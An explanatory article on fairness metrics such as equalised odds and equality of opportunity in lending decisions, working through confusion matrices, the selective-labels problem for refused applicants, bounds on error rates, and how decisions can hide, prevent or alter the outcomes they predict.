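# Fairness metrics when decisions hide or change the outcomes they predict

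## What do equalised odds and equality of opportunity measure?

Equalised odds and equality of opportunity are statistical criteria for judging whether a decision procedure discriminates between groups, such as racial groups or men and women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed both in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Supervised learning is the kind of machine learning in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. A bank might use such a program to score loan applicants, and a court might use one to decide who waits for trial at home. Both criteria compare how often the procedure errs in each group, which requires knowing each person's actual outcome.

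### The four cells of a loan decision

Take approval as the positive decision and repayment as the positive outcome. Crossing the decision with the outcome gives four counts, which statisticians call a confusion matrix. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from one group, group a, and that 800 of these applicants would repay a loan and 200 would default (the numbers are invented):

| | Would repay | Would default |
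|---|---|---|
| **Lender approves** | 600 true positives (TP) | 50 false positives (FP) |
| **Lender refuses** | 200 false negatives (FN) | 150 true negatives (TN) |

A false negative is therefore a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults.

Many papers use the opposite coding. People who work on criminal-justice risk scores tend to call the bad outcome positive, because the scores exist to predict it. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), a "positive" might be an arrest for a violent crime, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) likewise sets the outcome to 1 for a person who reoffends. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, warns that work on default prediction in lending also commonly treats default as the positive class, which inverts the meaning of false positives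 and false negatives. Under that coding, a creditworthy applicant whom the lender refused is a false positive, because the score predicted default but the applicant would have repaid. An approved applicant who defaults is a false negative.

Even careful authors can mix up the positive and negative outcomes. Hardt and colleagues give "default on loan" as an example of their outcome variable early in the paper, but later set the same variable to 1 for people who do not default. In its credit example, *Classification* describes the false positive rate as the rate of negative predictions among people who performed well, which is the false negative rate by the chapter's own definitions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) calls the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent". Before comparing two papers, it helps to check which outcome each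 one treats as positive.

### The two criteria

The true positive rate, TP/(TP+FN), is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay. In group a it is 600/800, or 75%. The false positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the approval rate among applicants who would default, which in group a is 50/200, or 25%. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so it does not depend directly on the proportion of repayers in the group.

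Write Ŷ for the decision (1 for approval), Y for the outcome (1 for repayment) and A for the applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as the independence of Ŷ and A conditional on Y. Put loosely, once you know whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group tells you nothing more about the decision. For two groups, a and b, that comes to a pair of equations:

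Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper line requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the lower line requires equal false positive rates. Equality of opportunity keeps only the upper line, so in lending it places no condition on how the lender treats people who would default. The rationale is that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group.

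Which outcome is coded as positive matters more for equality of opportunity than for equalised odds. Equalised odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups, so swapping the labels does not change the requirement. Equality of opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. If default is coded as positive, a lender must therefore refuse the same share of defaulters in each group, but it can refuse different shares of repayers.

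Now add a group b, also with 1,000 applicants, of whom only 500 would repay. To satisfy equalised odds the lender must approve 375 of those 500 repayers (75%) and 125 of the 500 defaulters (25%). It then approves 65% of group a and 50% of group b, which violates demographic parity, the requirement that the approval rate be the same in each group. It also violates predictive parity, the requirement that the repayment rate among those approved be the same in each group: 92% of the approved applicants in group a repay, against 75% in group b. The gap follows from a formula in *Classification*. If p is the share of a group that would repay, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, the repayment rate among the approved is

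TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different repayment rates (p), the share of approved applicants who repay must differ, unless the lender approves no defaulters or no repayers.

Hardt and colleagues call criteria like these "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of group, decision and outcome. With two groups, that distribution consists of eight numbers, one for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome in each group. An auditor doesn't need to know how the score works or see the applicants' files, which is a large practical advantage, but does need all eight numbers.

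### Why not simply require equal approval rates?

Demographic parity can be measured without outcome data, and many earlier papers had used it. Hardt and colleagues objected to it on two grounds, both of which they traced to work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

One problem with demographic parity is that it does not ensure fairness. A lender could choose carefully in group a and at random in group b, and it would pass as long as it approved the same percentage of each. In the example above, approving a random 65% of group b satisfies demographic parity, but it gives true and false positive rates of 65%, compared with 75% and 25% in group a. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has few past records from one of the groups. *Classification* describes an employer whose carelessly chosen hires from one group perform worse, which gives that group a bad track record.

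The other argument for equalised odds is that it always permits perfect prediction. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 800 people in group a and 500 in group b, which demographic parity would forbid. Equalised odds would allow it, because the lender's true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. A lender can therefore move towards the criterion by predicting better. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the criteria shift the burden of uncertainty onto the decision-maker. A lender that cannot tell who will repay in a small group may find it cheapest to turn most of that group away. Equality of opportunity requires it to approve the same share of repayers there as in other groups and absorb the extra defaults, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

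When groups repay at different rates, *Classification* points out that the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so a lender that equalises them predicts worse for some groups than it could. Equalised odds and equality of opportunity also treat the outcome as a measure of what people deserve, which is hard to defend where the outcome reflects past injustice. Error rates also don't show why they are equal or unequal. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics. In one, the most accurate score relies on race or a proxy for it. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which differs by race but does determine repayment. No oblivious test can tell the two cases apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend their criteria for finding and measuring possible problems, not for proving that a score is fair or unfair.

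### "Would repay if granted"

The table's column headings use the conditional "would repay" because some applicants are refused a loan. Suppose an applicant, Dana, asks for a loan of £5,000. Dana will either repay or default if the lender grants it, but can do neither if the lender refuses.

A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a particular decision. Y(grant) is Dana's outcome if the lender grants the loan, and Y(grant) = 1 means that Dana would repay it. This can be true even if the lender refuses the loan and no one ever finds out. The baseline decision is the one under which we define the outcome of interest. In lending, it is granting the loan. For a bail court, it is releasing the defendant, and for a child welfare agency deciding which reports of neglect to investigate, it is leaving the report uninvestigated.

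Written out in full, then, equality of opportunity in lending is the requirement that

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y(grant) = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y(grant) = 1, A = b).

Hardt and colleagues write the outcome as plain Y, the usual notation in supervised learning, which allows only one outcome per person. *Classification* states the underlying assumption that nothing done in response to the prediction can influence the outcome. The chapter adds that this assumption often fails in practice, as when a school predicts that a student will drop out and then steps in to prevent it. For an applicant whom the lender approves, Y and Y(grant) are the same. Y(grant) still has a value for Dana, who was refused, but the lender's records contain no Y that could stand in for it.

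### The credit-score case study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on real credit scores. Refused applicants did not spoil the test, as they might have, because of where the outcomes came from.

The data go back to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), a study that Congress had ordered in a 2003 law. The Federal Reserve obtained the credit records of 301,536 people as of June 2003 from TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies in the United States, and combined them with information on race from the Social Security Administration. In December 2004 TransUnion supplied updated records for the same people. The Federal Reserve then classed a person as "bad" if, during those 18 months, any of the person's accounts fell 90 days or more behind or went into bankruptcy, repossession, charge-off or collection. A new public record or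 a new entry from a collection agency had the same effect. (Hardt and colleagues give the window as 18 to 24 months, which is the usual range in the industry.)

The label describes a person's whole credit file, not the loan under decision, which doesn't appear in the data. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender who sees only the score and sets a cutoff. They worked out which people that lender would approve and how those people had done on accounts with other lenders. People below the imaginary cutoff still had outcomes because other companies had already extended them credit. According to the Federal Reserve, TransUnion built the score to predict trouble on existing accounts, so the score also had little to do with applicants. The Federal Reserve could only infer real refusals from cases in which a creditor had asked for someone's credit report and no new credit followed.

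With every cell full, the comparison was straightforward. The imaginary lender made money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which makes an approved defaulter about four and a half times as costly as a refused repayer. Hardt and colleagues left the score alone and changed only the cutoffs, choosing the most profitable ones that each rule allowed:

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
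|---|---|
| One cutoff for all races | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under a single cutoff, black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage, while equality of opportunity removed it by setting a separate cutoff for each race. Equalised odds cost the lender far more than equality of opportunity, because the score predicted default best for white people and the lender had to sort every group as poorly as the group it sorted worst. This required two cutoffs per group and a lottery for people who scored between them. *Classification* repeated the exercise on the same data, assuming that a default cost the lender six times what it earned from a borrower who repaid, and found that profit-maximising cutoffs gave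 Asian people twice the true positive rate of black people.

The broad label counts someone who lets a medical bill go to a collection agency as a defaulter, though the same person might well have repaid the loan in question. The Federal Reserve found that 28% of people were bad on this any-account measure, while only 3.4% of newly opened accounts went bad on a measure it designed to resemble the industry's own checks. Hardt and colleagues note that a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, corresponds to an 18% default rate on any account and roughly 2% on an individual new loan. They say they used the any-account measure because it better illustrates the difference between their two criteria.

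The data also lacked outcomes for some people. Hardt and colleagues describe the data as a sample of 301,536 scores, but that is the number of credit records. The Federal Reserve's tables show that 69,069 of those people lacked at least one of the two commercial scores in the study, and another 32,030 had scores but no clear good or bad outcome. *Classification* counts 174,047 people with a score, an outcome and one of the four racial categories. About 82% of the white people in the sample had both scores and a usable outcome, compared with 70% of the black people. The Federal Reserve found that most people without a score had no credit accounts. The analysis therefore excluded people outside the credit system, whether lenders had refused them or they had never applied.

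Hardt and colleagues say in their conclusion that their criteria need observed outcomes, "such as default rates in the loan setting". They add that supervised learning in general also needs them, and that many important applications meet this requirement. A credit bureau that sees most people's accounts with most lenders comes close to meeting it, but a bank that audits its own decisions has repayment records only for the people it approved.

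## What remains of these metrics when refused applicants have no outcome?

To see how much it matters that refused applicants have no repayment records, take a lender with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The numbers are again invented, and for the moment we can see all of them, including what each refused applicant would have done with a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
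| Approved and repaid (TP) | 650 | 360 |
| Approved and defaulted (FP) | 50 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid (FN) | 150 | 240 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (TN) | 150 | 360 |
| True positive rate | 650/800 = 81.25% | 360/600 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 50/200 = 25% | 40/400 = 10% |

This lender violates both criteria. It refuses 40% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 18.75% in group A. It also approves a larger share of defaulters in group A than in group B.

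The lender sees only 650 repaid loans, 50 defaults and 300 refusals for group A, and 360 repaid loans, 40 defaults and 600 refusals for group B. Equalised odds requires eight counts, but the lender has six, and the two refusal totals each combine two counts that it needs separately.

### The missing denominators

The argument that the lender can compute neither error rate goes like this:

1. Both criteria concern everyone who applied, including the people the lender refused.
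2. The lender observes repayment only on loans that it grants, so it cannot tell which refused applicants are false negatives and which are true negatives. It knows only the sum of the two.
3. The denominator of the true positive rate includes the false negatives, and that of the false positive rate includes the true negatives.
4. The lender therefore knows the numerator of each rate but not the denominator.

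Researchers call data like these selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the problem in bail decisions, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether that defendant would miss a court date. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to evaluators having to rely on data produced by the same decision system they hope to improve.

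The argument rests mostly on definitions and arithmetic. Anyone defending the metrics would have to argue either that they exclude refused applicants or that the lender sometimes learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

Hardt and colleagues' definitions cover refused applicants because they condition on the outcome and the group, not on approval. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) makes this explicit. Its algorithm receives a person's outcome only after a positive decision, but must satisfy the fairness constraint over the whole population from which people arrive.

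The lender might learn something about the missing outcomes from other lenders' records, or by approving some applicants at random, but it won't learn them by waiting. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) separates the period before anyone acts on a model's predictions, when no outcomes exist yet, from the period afterwards, when developers can often collect them. The lender can collect an approved applicant's outcome by letting the loan run, but a refused applicant's outcome is still missing years later.

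Real lending records also lack outcomes for reasons other than refusal. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) notes that a bank observes default only if it approves the applicant and the applicant then accepts the terms. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) began with about 212 million American mortgage applications that lenders had either approved or denied, and ended with usable repayment histories for about 39 million loans. Much of that drop is unrelated to refusals. The repayment data cover only about two-thirds of mortgages, and the researchers dropped loans that they could not match to a single application. In the example here, every approved applicant takes the loan and the lender keeps perfect records, so outcomes are missing only because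 of refusals.

The same problem arises in studies of diagnostic tests when doctors order a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, only for patients who test positive on a cheaper test. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) calls this "extreme verification bias" and works out what researchers can still calculate. In lending, that is the share of a group's applicants who receive a loan and repay it. This share equals p × TPR, where p is the proportion of the group that would repay. It is 80% × 81.25% = 65% in group A and 60% × 60% = 36% in group B. The lender knows the 65% and the 36%, but not p or TPR for either group.

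In medicine the products are sometimes enough to compare true positive rates. Broemeling imagines 82 patients who each have a CT scan and an MRI scan for lung cancer, with a biopsy for everyone who has at least one positive scan. CT detects 26 cancers and MRI detects 23. Nobody knows how many cancers both scans missed, but the total number of cancers is the same for each scan because the same patients had both. CT's true positive rate must therefore be 26/23, or about 1.13, times MRI's. Two groups of loan applicants are different people, with different and unknown numbers of good payers, so dividing 65% by 36% does not give the ratio of their true positive rates.

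### An audit that always passes

One shortcut is to delete the refused applicants, since their repayment field is blank, and compute the rates from everyone else. In group A that leaves 650 people who repaid and 50 who defaulted. The lender approved all of them, so the true positive rate is 650/650 and the false positive rate is 50/50. In group B the rates are 360/360 and 40/40. Both rates are therefore 100% in both groups, and the lender satisfies equalised odds.

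It would have done so whatever its decisions were. Suppose the lender had approved only ten people in group B and refused the other 990. If nine of the ten repaid, the rates would be 9/9 and 1/1. The audit returns the same result for every lender that has approved at least one repayer and one defaulter in each group. (Treating default as the positive outcome doesn't help. The lender predicted default for none of the remaining people, so both rates are then zero in every group.)

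*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this result for equality of opportunity as part of Proposition 3.1. Among approved applicants who would repay, the probability of having been approved is 1 in every group. The measured difference between any two groups is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, however large the real difference is.

The same proposition covers two other measures, for which the shortcut is misleading but not completely uninformative. One is accuracy, the share of applicants for whom the lender made the right decision. Among approved applicants, the lender was right for 92.9% of group A (650 of 700) and 90% of group B (360 of 400), a gap of about 3 percentage points. Among all applicants, it was right for 80% and 72%, a gap of 8 points. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a zero gap among approved applicants does not guarantee a zero gap overall.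 They also warn that a learning algorithm trained to shrink the gap among approved applicants can learn to mask the overall gap through its choice of whom to approve, for example by accepting people from each group until the accepted ones look alike.

An analyst who sees four rates of 100% will probably notice that something is wrong, but other ways of handling the missing outcomes give more believable numbers. If the analyst assumes every refused applicant would have defaulted, the true positive rates are still 100%, but the false positive rates become 14.3% in group A (50 of 350) and 6.25% in group B (40 of 640). An analyst could do this by accident, because selective labels are often written as the true outcome multiplied by the decision, which records a zero for everyone refused. If 1 means repayment, those zeros look like defaults. Rambachan and colleagues use this notation with 1 meaning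 default, so anyone who read their zeros literally would make the opposite mistake and assume every refused applicant would have repaid. They intend the zero only as a placeholder, but an analyst can't tell it from a real outcome by looking at the column.

The deletion problem also appears in milder forms. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that when doctors perform the definitive examination only on patients with a positive test, researchers will overestimate the test's sensitivity (its true positive rate) and underestimate its specificity (100% minus its false positive rate). The lender's audit is the limiting case, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Doctors can still follow up patients who did not have the definitive examination, whereas a lender cannot follow up a loan it never made. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in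 the lung), only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any later evidence of an embolism.

Lenders also test new scoring models on the people an old model approved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the "known good-bad" approach and warns that it can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness. A new model will reject some of the old model's borrowers, so its error rates are no longer fixed at 100%. These rates still leave out everyone the old model refused, even though they look like ordinary results.

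### What the lender can know without assumptions

The lender can work out every value of the error rates that is consistent with its records, without guessing what the refused applicants would have done. Economists call this partial identification, and much of it goes back to work that Charles Manski began publishing in 1989. The method starts by assuming only that a refused applicant's chance of repaying lies between 0 and 1. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) observe in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that this range is always valid.

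Let m be the number of refused applicants in group A who would have repaid. The lender knows only that m lies between 0 and 300. Group A's true positive rate is

650 / (650 + m),

which is 100% if m is 0 and 650/950, or 68.4%, if m is 300. In group B the corresponding number lies between 0 and 600, so the true positive rate lies between 360/960, or 37.5%, and 100%. The false positive rate in group A is 50/(350 − m), because everyone who would not have repaid is a true negative. The lender can therefore establish the following ranges:

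| | Lowest possible | Actual | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group A | 68.4% | 81.25% | 100% |
| True positive rate, group B | 37.5% | 60% | 100% |
| Gap in true positive rates (A minus B) | −31.6 points | +21.25 points | +62.5 points |
| False positive rate, group A | 14.3% | 25% | 100% |
| False positive rate, group B | 6.25% | 10% | 100% |
| Gap in false positive rates (A minus B) | −85.7 points | +15 points | +93.75 points |

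The gap in true positive rates is smallest if all 300 refused applicants in group A would have repaid and none of the 600 in group B would have. It is largest if the reverse is true. Both cases are very unlikely, but the lender can't rule out either from its records, so it can't tell which group it treats worse without a further assumption. Collecting more of the same data wouldn't narrow the ranges. With 100,000 applicants in each group and the same proportions, they would be exactly as wide, because their width depends on the share of applicants the lender refuses, not the sample size.

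The table slightly overstates the uncertainty because it treats the true positive rate and the false positive rate separately. Within a group, both depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid. Each one who would have repaid lowers the true positive rate and raises the false positive rate, so some pairs of values from the two ranges are impossible. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019), which studies a related problem, therefore considers only the true positive and true negative rates that all groups could have simultaneously, and finds the smallest and largest gaps between groups among them.

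The same method shows that this lender violates equalised odds, whatever the refused applicants would have done. If the true positive rates were equal, the ratio of false negatives to true positives would be the same in both groups. Group A has at most 300 false negatives to its 650 true positives, so group B could have at most 166 to its 360. At least 434 of group B's refused applicants would then be true negatives, which puts its false positive rate at 40/474, or 8.4%, at most. Group A's false positive rate is at least 14.3%, so the false positive rates would differ.

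Equality of opportunity places no condition on false positive rates, so the lender can't use them to rule it out. If 150 of the refused applicants in group A and 83 of those in group B would have repaid, both true positive rates are about 81%. The lender can therefore tell from its records that it violates one of the two criteria, but not that it satisfies either. A lender with different numbers of borrowers and defaults might not be able to establish even the violation.

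The lender needs little extra information to tell which group has the higher true positive rate. The product of p and the true positive rate is 65% in group A and 36% in group B, so group A has the higher true positive rate unless its members would repay at more than 65/36, or about 1.8, times the rate of group B's. In the example, the ratio is 80% to 60%, or 1.33. A lender with good outside evidence that repayment rates differ by less than a factor of 1.8 could conclude that it is refusing a larger share of good payers in group B, but not how much larger.

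Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, reach a similar kind of conclusion on a different question, whether an algorithm could be replaced with a better one. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates, and they make no assumption about why outcomes were recorded for some people and not others. For some algorithms, they show that no possible values of the missing outcomes would make the algorithm a defensible compromise between accuracy and fairness. In those cases they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The comparison works because they judge the old algorithm and its rivals on the same hypothetical outcomes. It also helps that their fairness measure, unlike an error rate,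 doesn't depend on outcomes.

### Why the refused applicants are unlikely to cancel out

The lender could ignore its mistakes among refused applicants when comparing groups if the ratio of false negatives to true positives were the same in both, because the true positive rates would then be equal. In the example, group A has 23 false negatives for every 100 true positives, and group B has 67.

The share of good payers whom the lender refuses is easy to confuse with the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. The lender refuses a larger share of good payers in group B because it refuses twice as many people there and approves far fewer. Yet the share of refused applicants who would have repaid is lower in group B, at 40% compared with 50%, so someone who looked only at refused applicants might think the lender was judging group B more accurately.

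*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) gives a general reason to expect this pattern when one group repays less often than another: lenders predict repayment imperfectly. The pattern can arise even if lenders aren't prejudiced and don't know who belongs to which group.

The best prediction from limited data is cautious. If a lender knows little about an applicant, its best guess will lie close to the average for people with similar data, and exceptionally reliable people will receive scores below their true ability to repay. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Where the data are related to group membership, as income usually is, the scores of different groups shrink toward different averages. In an earlier version of the paper, Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, derives a formula for the case in which ability and scores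 follow a normal distribution and the lender's data fully explain the difference between the groups. For someone with true ability t in a group with average ability μ, the expected score is

(1 − γ)μ + γt,

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures.

Suppose ability averages 60 points in group A and 50 in group B, and the score captures half of the variation in each, so γ is 0.5. An applicant with a true ability of 70 then has an expected score of 65 in group A and 60 in group B. With a cutoff of 62, the lender will usually approve the applicant from group A and refuse the one from group B, though they are equally able to repay. For likely defaulters with a true ability of 40, the expected scores are 50 and 45, so those from group A have a better chance of reaching the cutoff. The group with the lower average therefore tends to have a higher false negative rate,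 and the group with the higher average tends to have a higher false positive rate, as in the running example.

Deleting group membership from the data doesn't prevent this, because the lender in the formula never used it. Reich tested the claim on a Census Bureau survey of American households, using assets, debt and monthly income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of those with more than a high-school education reported paying, compared with 89% of the others. At every cutoff, the less educated group had lower true and false positive rates, although the score didn't use education. The imaginary lender's cutoff didn't affect who answered the survey, so Reich could fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix. However, the outcome was self-reported payment of household bills, which is only a rough substitute for repaying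 a new loan.

Reich also proves a result that does not require a normal distribution. The group with the lower repayment rate must have the lower true positive rate if two conditions hold. First, its share of approvals is no larger than its share of the people who would repay. Second, its approved applicants repay less often than the other group's, or its refusals are correct no more often. Both conditions hold in the example. Group B makes up 36% of approvals but 43% of the people who would repay, and 90% of its borrowers repay, compared with 92.9% in group A. The lender can see all these figures except the 43%, which depends on the refused applicants, so it cannot use the theorem to prove that it is treating group B worse. But the theorem makes equal error rates a poor default assumption.

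A lender can avoid this pattern by approving enough people from the lower-average group, perhaps with a lower cutoff, or by predicting that group's outcomes more accurately. Reich prefers better prediction through "affirmative information", which means gathering more data about applicants from the disadvantaged group so that their scores depend less on the group's average. In the survey, Reich scored less educated people using many more variables, including household finances, food security and family structure. The average squared error of their scores fell from 0.098 to 0.092, and their true positive rate rose at many cutoffs.

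At first, lowering the cutoff for the less educated raised their true positive rate further. Reich then let the imaginary lender choose new cutoffs to maximise its profit. Under the rule requiring equal true positive rates, the lender became stricter overall, so the rate fell for the more educated and rose only modestly for the less educated. With the extra data, the less educated gained more in most cases and the more educated lost almost nothing. The exceptions were lenders that lost so little money on defaults that they approved nearly everyone. With these lenders, more precise scores put some applicants below a cutoff they would otherwise have passed. The simulation also left out the cost of the data. Reich could measure the improvement in true positive rates because the survey recorded everyone's outcome, but a real lender that bought the data would still see only the outcomes of the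 people it approved.

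## Does the decision hide the outcome, change it, or bring it into being?

The calculations for groups A and B assumed that every refused applicant would either repay or default, and that the lender just couldn't see which. This assumption fits a medical test that nobody ordered. It fits less well when a loan was never made, and it doesn't fit at all when a decision changes what happens to people. If a doctor treats a patient at high risk of a stroke and the treatment prevents it, the patient's record will show no stroke, even though it is complete and accurate.

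### Hidden, undefined and altered outcomes

An outcome is hidden if it exists regardless of the decision, but only some decisions reveal it. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a clinic that has routine measurements for all its patients but a final diagnosis only for those it tested. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a test tomorrow could show which.

An outcome that can occur only after a particular decision is undefined when that decision isn't made. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, describe lending this way because a refused applicant has "not even an option" to repay. They contrast this with the usual setting in causal inference, where everyone has an outcome and the decision only determines which potential outcome we see. They set the lender's payoff to zero for every refused loan, because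 nobody could compute a payoff that depended on what the applicant would have done.

A decision alters an outcome if everyone has an outcome but the decision affects what it is. The stroke patient is an example, and so is a family that a child welfare agency investigates and helps.

| | Decision | Outcome of interest | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | Order no biopsy | Whether the patient has cancer | Nothing, though the answer exists |
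| **Undefined** | Refuse a loan | Whether the applicant repays it | Nothing, because no payment ever fell due |
| **Altered** | Treat a patient | Whether the patient has a stroke within a year | A correct answer that depends on the treatment |

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also lists selective labels and intervention effects as separate sources of error. It adds that the recorded outcome is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure, and that a decision can push the two in opposite directions. For example, enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their medical costs while improving their health. A hospital that uses cost as its measure of sickness would then record the patients it helped as sicker.

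The same decision can fall under different headings depending on how the outcome is worded. If the outcome is "offends after release", a defendant detained before trial has none, and Mitchell and colleagues note that researchers typically leave such people out of the data they use to build a model. If the outcome is "offends before trial", the detained defendant's outcome is almost certainly no. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) describes bail in this second way, with a potential outcome under detention of zero for everyone. An auditor therefore has missing outcomes to fill in under the first wording but complete data under the second, where the most dangerous defendants may look harmless because they were in jail.

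Researchers sometimes consider whether a decision hides or changes an outcome when choosing which outcome to predict. Some earlier work on child welfare predicted whether an agency would remove a child from home, which researchers can observe only for families that the agency investigates. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, instead predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. That outcome exists for every family, though an investigation may change it, an effect the researchers could then try to correct for.

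### Which case is lending?

Repayment of a loan is undefined for people who don't get the loan. If we write Y(grant) for whether Dana would have repaid the £5,000, we assume that there is a fact about this which we can't observe. The confusion matrix needs the same assumption, because its false negatives are the refused applicants who would have repaid and its true negatives are those who wouldn't have.

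The error rates need only probabilities, so they make sense even if there is no hidden fact about whether Dana would have repaid. Repayment depends on whether Dana would have fallen ill or lost a job in the following years, and perhaps nothing today determines that. A refused applicant with a 70% chance of repaying adds 0.7 to the expected number of false negatives and 0.3 to the expected number of true negatives. Group A's 150 false negatives among 300 refusals could be 150 certain repayers or 300 people who each had an even chance, and the true positive rate would be about 81% either way. Kilbertus and colleagues also rely on such probabilities. In their model, a refused applicant never has an outcome but does have a chance of repaying, given the applicant's features.

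So it hardly matters for the arithmetic whether we call the outcome hidden or undefined, but an undefined outcome needs a more careful description. We can ask whether an untested patient has cancer without specifying anything else, but to ask whether Dana would have repaid, we have to say which loan we mean.

A lender's refusal can also change a person's outcome on the Federal Reserve's any-account measure. Someone who can't get a cheap loan to pay off credit cards may fall behind on the cards, while someone else may stay out of trouble because they didn't take on new debt. The outcomes in Hardt and colleagues' case study therefore partly reflect what real lenders had decided about those people.

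### Repaid on what terms?

A loan officer decides whether to lend "and if so, under what terms" (Mitchell and colleagues), but fairness research usually reduces this to granting or denying the loan. The terms matter because they affect repayment. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks the applicant is likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely, an effect the paper calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

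For a refused applicant, then, Y(grant) has no single value until someone fixes the interest rate, amount and length of the loan. Suppose the estimate that 150 of the 300 people refused in group A would have repaid assumes the lender's standard interest rate. In practice the lender might have charged them more, and perhaps only 100 would have repaid at the higher rate. The true positive rate of 81.25% and false positive rate of 25% are correct if the refused applicants would have been charged the standard interest rate. If they would have been charged the higher one, the correct figures are 86.7% (650/750) and 20% (50/250).

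This gives a lender a way to look fairer by offering worse terms. In group B, 240 of the refused applicants would have repaid at the standard rate, which gives a true positive rate of 60%. Suppose the lender would have charged them so much that only 83 could have kept up the payments. The true positive rate becomes 360/443, or 81%, which matches group A's at the standard rate. The lender now satisfies equality of opportunity without approving anyone new, because 157 applicants who would have repaid at the standard rate would default at its hypothetical prices. An audit should therefore define repayment under the same terms for both groups, even if the lender would not have offered loans on those terms.

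For people who get a loan, the interest rate can change whether they repay. Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants it considers risky and charges them a high rate. At the standard rate 70 would repay, but at the high rate only 50 do. The 20 extra defaults make the lender's prediction that these applicants were risky look more accurate than it would have at the standard rate. Each borrower has a potential outcome for each rate, and the lender sees only the one for the rate it charged.

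### The five feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways a decision can feed back into the system that made it. The paper treats the system as a chain. A person enters it, has some underlying characteristics, and shows measurable features and later an outcome. A model trained on past cases turns the features into a prediction, which is then turned into a decision. The decision can feed back into five parts of this chain.

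| Loop | What the decision affects | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan or a refusal changes someone's ability to repay |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | The credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
| Model | The data used to train or test the model | Only approved applicants add a repayment record |
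| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

The model loop covers both hidden and undefined outcomes. Pagan and colleagues illustrate it with hiring programs that get data on skills only for people the employer hired, credit programs that get repayment data only for borrowers, and policing programs that record crime only where the police patrol. A burglary on an unpatrolled street is hidden because it still happened, while a refused applicant's repayment is undefined because there was no loan to repay. The classification groups them together because in both, a case enters the data only if the decision was positive. If a complete record for everyone entered the data regardless of the decision, there would be no model loop.

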